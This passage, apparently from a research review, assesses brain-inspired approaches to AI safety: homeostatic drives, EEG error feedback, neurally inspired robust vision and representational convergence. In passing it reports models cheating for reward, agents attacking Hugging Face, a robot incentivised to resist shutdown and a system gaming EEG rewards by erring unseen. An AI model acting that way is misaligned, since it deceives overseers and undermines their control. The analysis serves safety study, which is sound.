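It is also unclear whether the agents lacked a lasting motive. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings, argues that today's training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). If that explains the attack on Hugging Face, the agents already had a strong motive, but the wrong one, and adding a second would help only if it were strong enough to override the first.

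### Building a drive into an AI system

The nearest existing counterpart to hunger is homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward by keeping internal quantities near their targets. In a simple version, the drive $D$ is the total squared distance from the targets $h_i^*$, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces it:

$$D = \sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2, \qquad r = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

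Suppose that energy and water both have a target of 10, and a meal adds 3 units of energy. For an agent with 4 units of energy and 9 of water, the meal lowers $D$ from 37 to 10, a reward of 27. If the agent already has 9 units of energy, a meal that looks identical takes it past the target and raises $D$ from 2 to 5, a reward of −3. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such agents that learn from camera-like images to meet several needs at once, with no reward defined outside the agent's body.

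These needs are the agent's own, so they can conflict with human safety. For example, a robot driven to keep its battery charged has an incentive to resist being switched off. A drive that protected people would have to track something they care about, such as whether they are being harmed, using a measurement the system cannot alter. It would also have to keep influencing the system's behavior throughout a long task, even when other agents argue against acting on it.

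*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a design along these lines. It separates an adaptive drive from a general-purpose reasoner, keeps the drive going from one task to the next, and places the whole system inside a lasting "alignment boundary". Its experiments support one premise, that a drive shaped by consequences can arise separately from general reasoning and without a task-specific behavioural goal. They did not test the drive and the reasoner together, or the boundary that would have to keep people safe.

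### Taking feedback from people's brains

Developers might avoid building a drive into an AI system if it could respond directly to what people want. Most work on this uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's faint electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices a mistake, EEG picks up a response called an error-related potential. Robohub describes an early system from Daniela Rus's team at MIT, in which a robot signalled the choice it was about to make while a person watched. The system checked the person's EEG for an error-related potential, so the person did not have to learn to think in a prescribed way.

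An error response alone doesn't show what went wrong. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia tried to separate two kinds of mistake in *Neural Value Alignment* (Xin Xu et al., August 2026). In an example from iXBT's *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека*, a Russian news report on the work, a robot has the wrong goal if it brings coffee to someone who wanted water. If it goes to the tap when there is a bottle on the table, its goal is right but its method is unexpected.

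The researchers link these mistakes to two signals from the theory of learning. In their standard form, they are

$$\text{RPE} = r + V(s') - V(s), \qquad \text{SPE} = 1 - P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The reward prediction error (RPE) is the reward $r$ just received plus what the person now expects, $V(s')$, minus what they expected before, $V(s)$. The state prediction error (SPE) is large when action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to a situation $s'$ that seemed unlikely. If the person thought there was only a 10% chance that the robot would head for the tap, and it does, the SPE is 0.9, but the RPE is about zero because the person still expects water. If the person expected water worth 1 and got coffee worth 0.2, the RPE is −0.8.

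The team recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks and found a different pattern for each of the two errors, and a third when both occurred together. They trained a deep network to recognise these patterns. The AI system keeps its goal but changes its method when the network detects an SPE, and reconsiders what the person wants when the network detects an RPE.

The recordings came from real people, but the feedback's effect on an AI system's behaviour was tested in simulations. The system adapted faster after a sudden change of goal than versions that used only one of the signals or only the person's behaviour. It also worked better than existing methods when some of the feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement gives no figures for these results and does not report the decoding accuracy or the number of participants.

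Decoding accuracy matters a lot because most of a useful robot's actions are correct. If a robot makes mistakes on 50 of 1,000 steps, a decoder that catches 80% of mistakes but also flags 10% of correct steps will raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. About seven in ten corrections will then interfere with correct steps.

EEG also has trouble distinguishing good surprises from bad ones. Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, found that what looked like a signal of whether an outcome was better or worse than expected came from two overlapping responses, each tracking the size of the surprise. A decoder that fails to separate these responses could mistake a pleasant surprise for a complaint. For example, if the person is delighted that the robot brought the water with ice, the robot might wrongly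 start looking for a different goal.

Other teams use brain signals during training. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, added error signals from the brain to the reward of a robot arm learning to handle objects. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), twenty people wore EEG caps in a driving simulator, and a network learned to predict the strength of their brain responses from the scene in front of them. The researchers added this prediction to a driving program's reward, and the program got better at avoiding collisions. Once the network is trained, nobody in the car has to wear electrodes.

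An average improvement can hide individual decisions that got worse. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) therefore measures the gain separately for each decision $i$:

$$G_i = L(\text{without EEG})_i - L(\text{with EEG})_i$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss. Suppose that adding EEG raises the probability a robot gives to the right answer from 0.3 to 0.6 in one case and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 in another. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gains are 0.69 and −0.41. The average is positive, but in the second case the robot would have done better to ignore the person's brain. The study also swapped EEG recordings between samples at random, much as Li and colleagues shuffled their mouse data, and found evidence that the benefit depended on having the matching recording.

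Companies that develop these devices make much larger claims. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, Thorsten Zander, co-founder of Zander Labs, calls his team's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", but nothing in the experiments so far supports that. Where the number of participants is given, it is a few dozen at most, and the tasks are simple ones in which everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. The KAIST system might help a household robot find the right drink, but no one has shown that such feedback would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face while no person was watching each step.

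### Aggression, addiction and gamed rewards

Innate drives also make people violent, jealous and prone to addiction, so a faithful copy of the steering subsystem could be dangerous. Byrnes does not propose copying everything, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the design of reward functions as a research priority alongside the study of social instincts. Engineers could try to leave out the harmful drives, but these may share circuits with useful ones. If the circuit that produces pity also produces pleasure at an enemy's pain, removing that pleasure might damage pity too. Researchers would need a fairly complete account of the circuit to edit it safely, and they do not have one.

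Addiction is one way a learner can get a reward without doing what the reward is there to encourage. The brain's hunger system has a partial defence against this. In experiments described by Knowable Magazine, Amber Alhadeff's team gave mice a calorie-free gel with artificial sweetener. The gel quieted their AgRP neurons at first, but each bite had less effect as the mice learned that the gel contained no nutrients. Calories arriving in the gut quieted the neurons much more reliably. The brain uses taste as a quick signal and corrects it with a slower signal from the gut that is harder to fake.

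An AI system could have a similar two-stage reward if someone can build the equivalent of the gut. This might be easy for a delivery robot, since the customer either receives the parcel or doesn't. But building one that detects harm to people is the original problem again. For example, a robot rewarded when a microphone in the hall stops picking up a child's crying might comfort the child or shut the door, since either would earn the reward.

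Rewards based on brain signals have the same problem. A system that earns reward when its user's EEG shows no error response could learn to make its mistakes while the user is looking elsewhere. If a network predicts the responses instead, the system could drift towards situations in which the predictions are wrong. This is plausible because changes to an image that are too small to see can drastically alter the output of networks that predict activity in the human visual cortex. Penalties may not be enough to prevent cheating either. Christiano reports that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

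### A flinch and a considered judgement

A person's brain response within a second of an event may not match what they would want after thinking about it. Someone who has chosen to be vaccinated may still flinch at the needle, and someone on a diet may be delighted when a robot brings cake. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) separates two sources of human values. The first is inborn reward systems, including some specific to humans, such as those behind gift-giving and group loyalty. The second is what people have concluded by deliberating about their values over several thousand years of culture. Recordings of error responses capture at best a little of the first source.

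*Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* points out that most of this research records people's brain activity while they observe, for instance as they judge a virtual robot's movements. Choosing which object to pick up or where to go also involves memory, imagination and more abstract judgements of value, so recording from brain areas involved in such choices could help. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* explores how a program could use value signals from a monkey's prefrontal cortex to take a series of steps towards the reward the monkey has chosen. That would bring the program closer to the monkey's goal, but the signals would still reflect only what the monkey wants at that moment.

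The gap matters more for chatbots than for robot arms. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) infer people's preferences from EEG recorded while they read text, which would save them from having to rate it. People may already give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, but they can reconsider before they rate. A chatbot trained on their first reactions would lose that correction and might become more sycophantic. Existential Hope's interview with Zander also covers the risk of social networks using unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people.

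One way to limit the damage is to let brain signals adjust how a system does something, while people set the goal in words and can change it after thinking. The KAIST distinction between goal and method would help here, if decoders can make it reliably. A medical robot could respond to a patient's flinch by moving the needle more slowly, and still give the injection the patient had asked for.

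## What the cases share and where the analogy with the brain fails

The eight attempts took very different things from the brain, and researchers tested only some of them against the best methods not inspired by biology.

| Attempt | Taken from the brain | Property measured | Compared with | Better than the best non-biological method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking networks by brain-likeness | Recordings and human answers, as a yardstick | Resistance to weak attacks; sycophancy | Ordinary tests on difficult images | No, ordinary tests predicted robustness better |
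| Building in a model of V1 | Filters, cell types and noise | Accuracy under attack and on distorted images | Adversarial training; wavelets with plain noise | Only against weak attacks |
| Training on neural recordings | Activity of V1 and IT cells | Accuracy under noise and attack; human-like errors | Mostly undefended networks | No, where anyone tried adversarial training too |
| Testing attack-resistant networks against primates | Responses of neurons and people, as a yardstick | Sensitivity to the most damaging small changes | Adversarially trained networks | Single neurons were not; people were, by a factor of about two |
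| Training on similarity judgements | People's odd-one-out choices | Human-like similarity and doubt; accuracy on unfamiliar images | Original models; copies trained without human choices | About level on unfamiliar images |
| Imitating visual development | The growth of acuity, contrast and colour vision | Shape bias; accuracy on damaged and attacked images | Ordinary and adversarial training | On hidden shapes; untested against strong attacks |
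| Reading networks with neuroscience methods | Recording, lesions, stimulation, sparse coding | Success at finding and repairing faults | Unrepaired networks; simpler methods | Unclear, with few direct comparisons |
| Copying motives | Innate drives; brain responses to errors | Adapting to a person's goal; avoiding collisions | Systems without brain signals, often simulated | In small tests of feedback; nobody has built the full system |

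None of the training methods or designs beat adversarial training at the attack strengths that benchmarks normally use. Some of the better results came from comparisons with weak alternatives. For example, Lu and colleagues' method beat adversarial training on most everyday damage to images, but in the VOneNet tests adversarial training did worse on such damage than no defence at all. Their result on shapes hidden in scenes is more convincing, because they also tested a network trained on pictures repainted in other styles, and it named only 14.3% of the hidden shapes, less than half as many as their own network. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that their gains on images that models tend to get wrong are comparable to those of methods designed for such images.

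### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining a system: the task it performs, the procedure it follows, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. A shop till's task is to add prices, its procedure is to add digit by digit and carry, and its mechanism might be a chip or a set of gears. Two tills can share a task and a procedure but have no parts in common.

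Mineault and colleagues use these levels to sort proposals for safer AI, and the eight attempts can be sorted the same way. Copying motives addresses the task. Similarity judgements and neural recordings supply representations, which Marr treated as part of the procedure. VOneNet's filters copy a procedure, but its noise imitates the irregular firing of real cells, which belongs to the mechanism. The developmental diet doesn't fit any of the levels, because they describe a working system rather than how it came to work.

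Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. VOneNets and adversarially trained networks both resist weak attacks, and they match V1 about equally well. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNet explained 37.5% of the variation in V1 responses, in the middle of the range for adversarially trained networks. But *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, a 2021 analysis of these networks' activity, found that the two kinds become robust by different mechanisms. In noisy networks such as VOneNets, the responses to an original picture overlap with the responses to its attacked version, which makes the attack less likely to work. A developer who knew only a network's V1 score and its accuracy under weak attack could not tell which kind it was, or how well it would resist a stronger attack.

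Mineault and colleagues doubt that copying the brain at any single level is enough. Simulating its cells in detail is probably many years away and would waste computing power. But researchers who copy only the brain's task or its procedure may leave out the detail that makes it robust.

### The four premises

The argument for turning to neuroscience begins with the claim that human perception fails less often than AI perception, or fails more predictably. People are still better than models at counting, coping with changes of viewpoint and resisting attacks, but models do better on several extreme distortions. The evidence on predictability is more consistent, since people's mistakes usually overlap more with other people's than with a model's.

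The primate tests undermine the premise that the brain's individual neurons are unusually stable. Guo and colleagues could disturb all 21 of their recording sites with designed changes. Random noise had much less effect, which they think explains why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

In half of the cases, the weakest premise is the next one, that identifiable properties of the brain explain the human advantage. A brain-likeness score combines many properties without showing which of them matter. Work on VOneNet did isolate one property, its noise, but generic filters with plain noise worked better at standard attack strength. The robustness from the developmental diet may come from the mixture of good and poor images, regardless of their order. And nobody has found the circuit that makes a person pity someone in pain, so engineers who want to copy human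 motives don't yet know what to copy.

The weakest premise in the case for training on neural recordings is that engineers can transfer the brain's useful properties. The recordings are noisy and cover few cells in most areas, and the gains from inferior temporal (IT) cortex data did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This is less of a problem for VOneNet because its designers could write its V1 model as equations.

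The last premise is that a system with these properties behaves more safely. The case for similarity judgements is weakest here, because the experiments measured accuracy and choices between pictures, but not what a system does with what it sees. Interpretability borrows methods from neuroscience, so it doesn't depend on the claims about human perception, but it needs its own version of this premise, that finding a fault lets a developer repair it. This was true of CLIP's trouble with written labels, but the same repair barely helped the newer chatbots.

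The conclusion needs all four premises, and no case provides good evidence for all of them. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%.

### Bodies, experience, timing and energy

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) list many differences between brains and AI systems in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research plan from a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They treat these differences as reasons to copy more of the brain, but the differences are also reasons to doubt that a part of the brain will work when engineers copy it without the rest.

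Brains evolved together with bodies. A fly's visual system is tuned to the patterns of motion that its own flight creates, and an owl's hearing to the shape of its head. A network that learns to label photographs has no body and is trained only to get the labels right. This difference weakens the case for transfer from brains to networks, because filters that suit a monkey's moving eyes may not suit a camera fixed to a car. It also makes it harder to justify copying motives such as hunger, which exist to keep a body alive.

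Animals also learn from continuous experience. Cai and colleagues stress that infants see scenes that change smoothly, while most networks train on separate photographs. Networks also usually stop learning once they are in use, so a medical classifier trained at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners and be unable to correct itself. If people see robustly because they never stop learning, copying the wiring of an adult brain will leave out the cause of that robustness.

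The difference also matters for the developmental diet. Lu and colleagues point out that a child has to use its eyes while they are still developing, and can get by with poor vision for a time because its parents look after it. Poor vision doesn't endanger a network in training, so the order that suits a child may not be the best one for a network. Continuous learning would also have a drawback for safety. Zador and colleagues warn that systems that keep changing are harder to certify, since the system that passed a test may not be the one in use a year later.

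Networks and brains also differ in timing. A standard vision network works in a single pass, whereas the brain has at least as many connections carrying signals back to earlier areas as carrying them forward. The exact timing of a brain cell's spikes can also carry information, but most brain-likeness scores discard that timing by counting spikes over about a tenth of a second. A network can therefore match the counts without copying the process that produced them.

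The brain also responds at several speeds. One reflex steadies the eyes about 10 milliseconds after the head moves, and the cerebellum corrects that reflex over hours or days. Zador and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for robots, with fast lower layers that have formal safety guarantees and slower layers that learn. The car in Tempe had something similar in Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

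Energy limits are the last of these differences. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 4.4 megawatt-hours over 25 years. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, more than 11,000 times as much. This comparison favors the brain, because it leaves out the energy used by evolution and the fact that millions of people can share one model. Some of the brain's features may exist to save energy and not to make vision robust, so engineers have to test each one to find out which are worth copying for robustness. A feature could also serve both purposes. Only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, which saves energy, and Zador and colleagues argue that such sparse activity also makes its signals more resistant to noise.

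### Do capable systems converge?

These differences would matter less if capable systems came to represent the world in the same way, whatever they were made of. Huh and colleagues proposed this idea in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that more capable vision and language models were more alike in which inputs they represented as similar, and suggested that the models were approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If brains approach the same statistical model, ordinary engineering should eventually produce human-like representations without help from neuroscience.

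Some evidence from brains supports this. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report a match between high-level visual activity in the human brain and large language models, which learn mainly from text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tests a stronger version of the hypothesis, that researchers can translate between two systems without showing them the same inputs. It describes a way to recover a shared space directly from different people's brain data. This is evidence that people's brains resemble one another, but the method uses AI models only to check the result.

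Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a flaw in the measurements behind the hypothesis, which they describe in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose that two networks each have $d$ units, and that all the units vary independently and by the same amount. Over $n$ images, the simple version of CKA gives them a score of roughly

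$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,000 images, two unrelated networks of 100 units would score about 0.09, and two of 1,000 units would score about 0.5. Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

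Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the images for one network, so that its responses no longer corresponded to the other's, and repeating the comparison many times. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall organisation then disappeared.

Agreement about close neighbours survived. To measure it, researchers find the $k$ images that each network treats as most similar to a given image, and count how many appear on both lists. With $n$ images in total, the fraction expected to overlap by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 images, however large the networks are. The networks agreed about which images are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that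 structure converges more than exact distances do.

This narrower kind of convergence fits the finding by Muttenthaler's team that vision models, before retraining, handled close comparisons better than broad ones. Such convergence gives a supervisor limited reassurance, because two systems can both place a husky nearest to other dogs and still differ in how they relate dogs to fish, or in how they treat a husky image that an attacker has altered.

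Shared design also explains some of the resemblance. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The trained models agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Systems can therefore represent a problem in similar ways without being able to solve it. Shared design is less likely to explain similarities between networks and brains, because their designs differ much more.

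Other evidence counts against full convergence between networks and people. *MAME* used people's feedback to explore images that look the same to an observer despite physical differences, and found that models matched people on high-level features but not on low-level processing. Linsley and colleagues found that accuracy and the amount of training data predicted how well weaker networks matched monkey IT. Among the most accurate networks, none of the design choices they examined explained the differences in fit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that two systems with similar internal structures may still not represent the same things, and suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

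### People are not safe either

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful copy of the human brain would also have human faults, such as favouring its own group. Baldi and Segerie go further, arguing in an essay on "natural intelligence safety" that human intelligence has never been safe by itself and that people rely on several layers of protection against it, including inborn empathy, upbringing, moral rules, laws and the police. Most of these layers lie outside the brain, so a machine that copied only the brain would lack them.

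Mineault and colleagues propose selective copying, which is a good answer for vision because nothing suggests that a network needs human tribalism to recognise a stop sign in the snow. The proposal is less convincing for motives, because useful and harmful drives may share circuits.

Another problem is that companies can run the same AI system in many places at once, since AI systems, as Baldi and Segerie note, can be copied exactly and brains cannot. If one driver misreads an unusual junction, the next may well read it correctly, but a thousand cars running the same network could all make the same mistake, however human-like the network is.

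### Do these methods raise capability more than safety?

Brain-inspired methods might also improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Zador and colleagues present their plan mainly as a way to close gaps in what AI can do. One of their long-term goals is a computer that matches today's large AI clusters while using less than a kilowatt. That would save a lot of energy, but it would also let far more people run powerful systems, which would make those systems harder to oversee. Even the retraining on similarity judgements made models better at learning from a single example.

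In perception, progress in capability is hard to separate from progress in safety. A car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is both more capable and safer, and companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't reduce accuracy. But the benefit depends on who uses the system. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that people can use computer vision to discriminate and invade privacy. Making a network harder to fool also makes a surveillance camera that uses it harder to evade.

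Mineault and colleagues therefore prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. VOneNet looks good by that standard, since it gained resistance to weak attacks and lost a little accuracy on unaltered images. Interpretability also looks good when it exposes a fault, though developers can use the findings to build a stronger system. The objection is strongest against broad programmes to make AI learn and act like an animal, and weakest against narrow repairs to systems already in use.

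### Does AI still need neuroscience?

Researchers also debate whether AI has anything left to learn from the brain. Zador and colleagues argue that it does. They note that Hubel and Wiesel's work on visual cortex led to convolutional networks, and that reinforcement learning developed alongside research on the brain's reward signals. They also trace the attention mechanism in transformers to the way the cortex selects what to process. They doubt that larger models alone will overcome AI's trouble with physical action, learning after deployment and energy use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) also suggests that the brain's variety of cells and complex connections could show how to improve AI.

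Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, is more sceptical about how much the brain has contributed to AI lately. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he uses an analysis of citations to argue that the link between the two fields is real and growing, but narrow. What passes from AI to neuroscience is mostly tools, while much of what passes the other way is old concepts. Duarte thinks recent advances in AI owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience in how they work. But he points out that the brain is still the only known example of fully general intelligence, and he wants researchers to widen the link.

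The two sides agree about much of the early history and differ mainly over recent systems. Citations may understate neuroscience's influence on AI because they can miss ideas that engineers absorbed long ago and no longer credit, while loose resemblances, such as the one between attention in transformers and attention in the cortex, may overstate it. Neither argument settles what neuroscience will contribute next. Zador and colleagues propose measuring progress on one of the gaps they describe with shared tests of whether a system that keeps learning gets worse gradually, rather than all at once, as conditions move away from those it was trained on.
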